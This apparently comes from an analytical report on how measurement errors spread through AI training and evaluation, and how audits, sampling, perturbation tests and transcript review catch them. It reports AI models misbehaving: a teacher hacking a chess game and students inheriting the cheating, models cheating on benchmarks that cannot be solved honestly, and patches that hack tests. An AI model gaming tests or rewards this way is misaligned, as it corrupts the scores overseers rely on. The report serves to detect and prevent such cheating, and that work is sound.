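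Traits more serious than a favourite animal can also pass from a teacher model to a student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. A student that learned from those answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another experiment, the teacher cheated in a chess game it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

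A trait generally passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same base model. Cloud's team found that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The method of fine-tuning also matters. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open models the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the prompt. A student with a taste for wolves named them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with an empty system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

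Dubiński's successful students all used LoRA, so those results do not resolve this objection. The original results with GPT models are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI does not say how its fine-tuning service works. Subliminal learning could therefore carry errors between models of one family, but nobody has shown that it did so in any of the eight cases. Any model can also learn a visible habit by imitating text that contains it. This ordinary route is better established and has neither limit.

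### Graders and tools that many teams share

Combining several graders works well when they make different mistakes, but language models used as graders often make the same ones. Gehrmann had two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, judge whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The two models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters in the original study agreed 73% of the time. Yet each language model in the experiment matched the human label in only about 70–74% of cases.

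These figures imply a large overlap in the models' errors. If two models are each right 72% of the time and agree 89% of the time, they must both be wrong on about 22% of the summaries. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 8%. The second model repeats roughly four fifths of the first one's mistakes. Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the human labels, since the raters often disagreed too. But a team that trains with one of these models and tests with the other has a much less independent check than it seems.

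A shared benchmark has a similar effect. Broken tasks in SWE-bench lowered the scores of every company's models, so no company's result stood out. A fault in shared software can also reach many training runs. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line mistake in TRL, a widely used open-source training library, that corrupted the updates in some GRPO runs while the training loss fell as usual.

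Improving one grader can make a combination of graders worse. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google point out in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that this happens if the improved part's remaining errors correlate more strongly with those of the other parts.

### Unknown users and old numbers

The Google engineers also described a danger they called "undeclared consumers". One team's model writes its predictions to a file or a log, and another team starts using them without telling anyone. Engineers under deadline pressure use whichever signal is most convenient. The team that built the model cannot know whom an error, or its correction, will affect.

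Correcting a signal can harm the systems that use it, because they adapt to its faults. Suppose a grader scores every answer 0.1 too high, and a second team keeps all answers above 0.8 as training data. The grader's owners fix the error without announcing it. An answer that used to score 0.85 now scores 0.75, and the second team loses much of its data. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old signal until its users have checked the new one, though the copy has to be maintained and may go out of date.

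Two systems can affect each other without sharing any data. The paper's example is stock-market models at two investment companies, where a bug in one changes the prices the other responds to. Chatbots could be linked in a similar way if one company's model spreads a verbal habit across the web and another company trains on web text.

Anyone can use a published number without telling its publisher. A correction on METR's page does not change articles or forecasts that already copied the old figure. Anyone who had used the uncorrected Chinchilla constants in their own calculations had to redo them, which takes much more work than correcting a quoted figure.

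### When an error goes no further

Random errors mostly cancel out when a decision depends on many measurements. The average of 100 independent scores has a tenth of the noise of a single score. Reinforcement learning averages over far more attempts than that, which helps explain why reversing so many marks did little harm to a small Qwen model's training. Averaging helps less with a decision a team makes once, such as picking a winner from a single round of tests.

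A second measure can keep an error from affecting a decision if it is available in time and doesn't share the first measure's faults. The record of commands stopped the error caused by a coding model reading leaked repairs, and two sound estimates of the slope kept a faulty one from determining Chinchilla's size. The second measure also needs enough weight in the decision, which OpenAI did not give its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

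An error also does little harm if no decision depends on its size, as with the BrowseComp scores of Opus 4.6. METR's mistake was harmless to companies making broad plans, but the difference between 14.5 hours and 12 would have mattered to a company whose rules required new safeguards at 13 hours.

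## How the errors were found, and which checks would have caught them

The harm an error does also depends on how soon someone finds it. In the eight cases, people usually found the error by looking at something other than the faulty number.

| Who found it | Fault | What led them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Users and staff | Flattery by GPT-4o | Strange answers |
| Users and staff | Goblins in GPT-5 models | A word that kept coming back |
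| A researcher at Anthropic | Rigid grading in CORE-Bench | Reading through the tasks |
| Outside researchers | Slope of the 2020 scaling law | New training runs |
| Outside researchers | Constants in the Chinchilla formula | Fitting the same data again |
| Outside researchers | Stories missing from a training set-up | A model that nearly always gave the same letter |
| Outside reviewers | Graded reasoning in Claude Opus 4 | A question to Anthropic |
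| Outside reviewers | The survey about Opus 4.6 | The choice of answers |
| Deliberate audits | Broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Pro | Reviews of the tasks by engineers and agents |
| Automated scan | Graded reasoning at OpenAI | A search of past training runs |
| Automated analysis | Leaked repairs in a coding experiment | Unusual commands and longer answers |

The table leaves out METR's time horizon because METR did not explain in its correction note how the error was found. The table also includes only errors that somebody found, so readers can infer little from it about how many errors each route misses.

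The faulty number showed signs of trouble in only three of the eight cases, and all three signs were ambiguous. Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed, which could also have meant that the models had stopped improving. Two of the 2020 scaling laws contradicted each other, but only at a size far beyond any model of the time. Opus 4.6 scored near the limit of its AI research tests, but the scores did not show how capable the model was. In the other five cases the number looked normal or like good news, as did the higher score that came from the leaked repairs.

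### Evaluation blindness

Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for cases where a system is failing but every measure in use looks normal. In one example, a deployed system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if the team could have detected the failure by adding a measure, as it could here by tracking variety, and structural if no calculation on the available data would reveal the failure.

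Bajaj also collected 36 public incidents involving AI systems and classed 53% as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. That share is not an estimate for AI failures in general, because court records and news reports include only incidents that someone discovered.

Bajaj's most detailed example is the mistake in the TRL training library, which concerned the KL penalty in GRPO. A model often makes several updates from one batch of attempts, so after the first update it is no longer quite the model that wrote them. To allow for this, the library can multiply each token's penalty by a ratio:

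ratio = probability of the token under the current model / its probability under the model that wrote it

With one optional setting, TRL used a single average ratio for the whole answer instead of a separate ratio for each token. In an invented example, an answer has two tokens with penalties of 0.3 and 0.1 and ratios of 2 and 0.5. The correct total is 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65. TRL averages the logarithms of the ratios, which gives an average ratio of 1 and a total of 0.40. If the two ratios were swapped, the correct total would be 0.35 and TRL's total would be too high.

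According to Bajaj, the loss, rewards and benchmark scores all looked normal throughout the affected runs. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a specification from DeepSeek.

The library's documentation supports Bajaj's main point but not all the details. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives the formula with a separate ratio for each token and credits it to DeepSeek-V3.2. Bajaj credits DeepSeek-V3 and uses a different ratio, which divides by the token's probability under the model before training.

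Bajaj also overstates the error's reach by writing that it affected every GRPO run with the optional setting. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, written when version 1.6.0 was current, lists the KL penalty, the correction and the single average ratio as off by default, so a user had to turn on all three to get the error. The published recipe for the average ratio sets the KL penalty to zero, so anyone who copied it avoided the error. By version 1.10.0 the correction was on by default. The number of affected runs is unknown, but it was probably a small share of all GRPO runs.

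A normal-looking loss is weak evidence that the model is learning anything useful. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so in the simplest set-up they nearly cancel out of the reported loss. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, someone replying to a user multiplied the run's KL divergence, about 0.00055, by its weight, 0.04, and got 0.000022, almost exactly the reported loss. In such a run, the loss starts near zero and tends to rise as the model moves away from its starting point, whether or not it is learning.

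### Could a check during training have caught it?

The TRL error could have been caught during training. The standard log would not have helped, since it records averages such as the mean reward and the mean KL divergence. But the program already had the probability of every token, so it could have recalculated the penalty for one batch token by token and compared the totals. This check would have exposed the mistake even on the two-token example. Bajaj calls the error structural, arguing that no measure taken during training could have revealed it without an outside specification. But Bajaj's own table lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect it, so by Bajaj's definitions the error was incidental.

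Bajaj is right that somebody has to write down the correct formula before a program can check it. That applies to any bug, though.

Comparing code with the mathematics has exposed related errors. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that common ways of programming the KL penalty do not enforce it as intended. Some ignore how changing an early token alters the tokens that follow, so they miss part of an update's effect. The paper lists TRL among the projects that might be affected.

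A related check is to run a program on data for which the right answer is known. METR could have simulated results for a model with a horizon of 12 hours and checked whether its program returned 12 hours. The same test on simulated training runs would have shown that the Chinchilla fitting program stopped too early.

### Reading random samples

The simplest check for a faulty grader is to read what it received. If a share *p* of episodes has a fault, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one of them is

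1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Redwood Research suggested reading 100 samples of the exact text or data that went into the reward. The table applies the formula to the known cases of graded reasoning.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller error in Opus 4.6) | 1% | about 30,000 |

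A hundred samples would almost certainly have included the larger Anthropic error, since the chance of missing an 8% fault is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. They would almost certainly not have included the smaller one.

The reader also has to recognise the fault. Redwood Research points out that someone who doesn't know that graders should never see the reasoning may not report an exposure. If they notice only one exposure in ten, the chance of catching the 8% fault with 100 samples falls from nearly 100% to 55%.

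Choosing samples well can make up for having few of them, because rare faults often cluster. The smaller error in Opus 4.6, for example, affected only one kind of request. If a training run has 500 kinds of task and an error affects every episode of one kind, reading one episode of each kind is certain to include an affected episode, while reading 500 episodes drawn at random might not. Redwood Research also suggests examining the parts of training with the most influence, such as the end, more closely.

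### Changing an input and comparing the scores

A team can also test a grader by changing only something that should not matter, such as the reasoning in a finished attempt, and scoring both versions. If the grader is deterministic, any difference between the scores proves that the reasoning reached the grader. Redwood Research notes that the test can work with a grader whose scores vary, as long as the difference is larger than the usual variation.

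The team needs fewer tests when an edit changes the score more. Suppose repeated scores for the same attempt have a standard deviation of 0.1, and rewording the reasoning shifts the average score by 0.02. Detecting that shift with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 400 pairs of scores. If the team instead inserts a confession of cheating and the score drops by 0.2, a handful of pairs should be enough. The most useful edit is therefore one that would change the score a lot if it reached the grader.

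An unchanged score does not prove that the grader had no access to the reasoning, because the grader may have received it and ignored that particular change. This is one reason to search the grader's inputs directly, as OpenAI did with its scan. But the effect on the score is what matters for training, because text that never changes the reward puts no pressure on the model.

The test can also be reversed, by changing an input that should affect the score and checking that the score changes. In the experiment on misleading arguments, the researchers could have replaced the story with an unrelated one before training anything and seen that every score stayed the same.

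### Reviewing transcripts for cheating

A grader usually records whether a model succeeded, while the transcript also shows how. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for its staff to read every transcript. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI used language models to review them. For each benchmark, the reviewer received a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what did and did not count. It also had an "other" category and a separate flag for unintended solutions, so it could report tricks nobody had listed.

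CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. This is the right standard for judging a measurement, because a score is wrong if the model looked up the answer, even if nobody told it not to.

The reviewers don't have to be very accurate to save a lot of work. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a reviewer catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 real cases and 495 honest ones. Only about 15% of the flags are correct, but people have to read 585 transcripts instead of 10,000. Treating every flag as cheating would wrongly fail 495 honest attempts.

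Transcripts can also reveal false fails, such as when a model solves the task but is marked wrong for rounding its answer. The UK's AI Security Institute reads transcripts because a pass rate alone can't show whether a model would solve more tasks with a better scaffold, which was the doubt about Opus 4.6 (*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*).

Reviewing transcripts is much better at finding some kinds of cheating than others. A command that opens a project's history appears in the transcript, but a repair that the model remembers from training may leave no trace. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic developed a check that doesn't depend on a reviewer. They made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so every pass was a false pass. CAISI reports that some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and that more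 capable models generally cheated more.

### Checking tasks before and during training

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an unusually thorough set of checks on training tasks. The company started with several million tasks, kept nearly one million, and trained Beam on more than 100 million rollouts. Different kinds of task went through different checks, and the table shows what the main checks can and cannot catch.

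| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution must pass five times out of five | Impossible tasks and broken software | Tests that accept only the reference solution |
| A script that does nothing must fail five times out of five | Tests that pass anything | Tests that accept a plausible but wrong solution |
| An agent writes a different valid solution and runs the tests | Tests that are too strict | Alternatives the agent doesn't think of |
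| An agent writes a wrong solution and tries to pass | Tests that are too lenient | Tricks the agent doesn't find |
| Staff remove later project history | Copied repairs | Remembered repairs |
| The patch runs in a separate environment | Tampering with the grader's files or settings | Tricks inside the patch itself |

The two scripted checks are easy to run but miss some errors. The scikit-learn task that required an exact warning message would have passed both, because the original fix passes its tests and an empty patch fails them. Five runs are also too few to reliably find tests that fail at random. A test that wrongly fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five.

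The agents' checks address the faults that damaged SWE-bench. The agent that looks for lenient tests has to list the task's requirements before it sees the hidden tests or the reference solution, so that they don't influence its reading of the task. In another review, models judge each task on three criteria without seeing the reference solution. Each criterion is judged three separate times, and one negative judgment removes the task. If each judgment has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good task, and these errors are independent, nine judgments reject 37% of good tasks. A company with millions of candidate tasks can discard that many, but the makers of a 500-task benchmark might not be able to.

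Reflection AI kept looking for faults during training. It had another model examine patches that had passed the tests, and withheld the reward from those the model judged to be hacks. Other judges investigated tasks that no attempt had solved, to see whether they were hard or broken, and checked whether successful solutions had exploited gaps in the tests.

Using such a judge in the reward is risky because, as Redwood Research warns, penalising only the hacks a developer can see may push a model towards hacks that are harder to see. Running patches in a separate environment avoids this problem because it removes an opportunity to cheat without relying on detection. A developer can also keep one detector out of training and use it only to measure how much cheating remains.

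### Auditors with the same blind spots

AI auditors make these checks affordable, but they may miss the same things as the models they check. Suppose one auditor misses a faulty task 40% of the time. Three auditors would all miss it 6.4% of the time if their errors were independent, but still 40% of the time if they always made the same mistakes. The two models that Gehrmann compared shared about four fifths of their apparent mistakes, so the rate for real auditors may be closer to 40%.

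It helps to require evidence that a person or program can check. For example, an agent that claims a test is too strict can supply a working solution that the test rejects. Someone still has to agree that the solution is valid, but that is easier than judging the whole task from scratch. Reflection AI also had human experts check its automated judges' verdicts on terminal tasks, and it revised the judges' instructions when the judges missed a fault.

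Planting known faults would show how many of them an auditor misses. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a coding agent has to repair a deliberately broken reinforcement-learning program. In one task, a change to the reward removes the difference between a treasure worth 10 points and one worth 1. In another, a temperature sensor reads 5°C too high. The agent is scored on how well the repaired program performs, so a convincing but wrong diagnosis gets no credit.

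The benchmark has no results yet, and earlier work gives some reason for caution. Rachum and colleagues cite a study showing that auditing tools that score well when tested alone often fail to help an AI investigator. In another study, giving models full records of a program's execution helped them repair the program in only two of six set-ups.

### Cost and delay

Reading 100 grader inputs at five minutes each takes about eight hours, a short delay even for a company that may not want to wait to launch. Reflection AI used about 10,500 processors for four weeks to train Beam, or 252,000 processor-hours a day. A fault that forced a restart after three weeks would waste more than five million processor-hours. At that scale, a day of reading before the run starts is worthwhile even if it finds a serious fault only occasionally.

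A stronger objection is that some faults are hard to find before training because, as Redwood Research notes, a team may not yet have a representative sample of its tasks. A short trial run can supply one, although it won't include behaviour that the model learns later. Another check after training comes too late for that model but can protect the next one. Redwood Research thinks such a check might have prevented the exposure in Mythos Preview.

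### Audits that look only at surprising results

People tend to investigate results they don't like or don't expect. These investigations, such as OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic's follow-up to its survey, find errors mostly in one direction, and correcting only those errors can make the final number less accurate.

The remedy is to also review some unsurprising results, chosen at random. One study found that 7.8% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. At that rate, a careful review of 50 random passes would have had a 98% chance of including at least one wrong patch. If reviewers check 300 random passes and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all passes are wrong, provided they would recognise a wrong patch.
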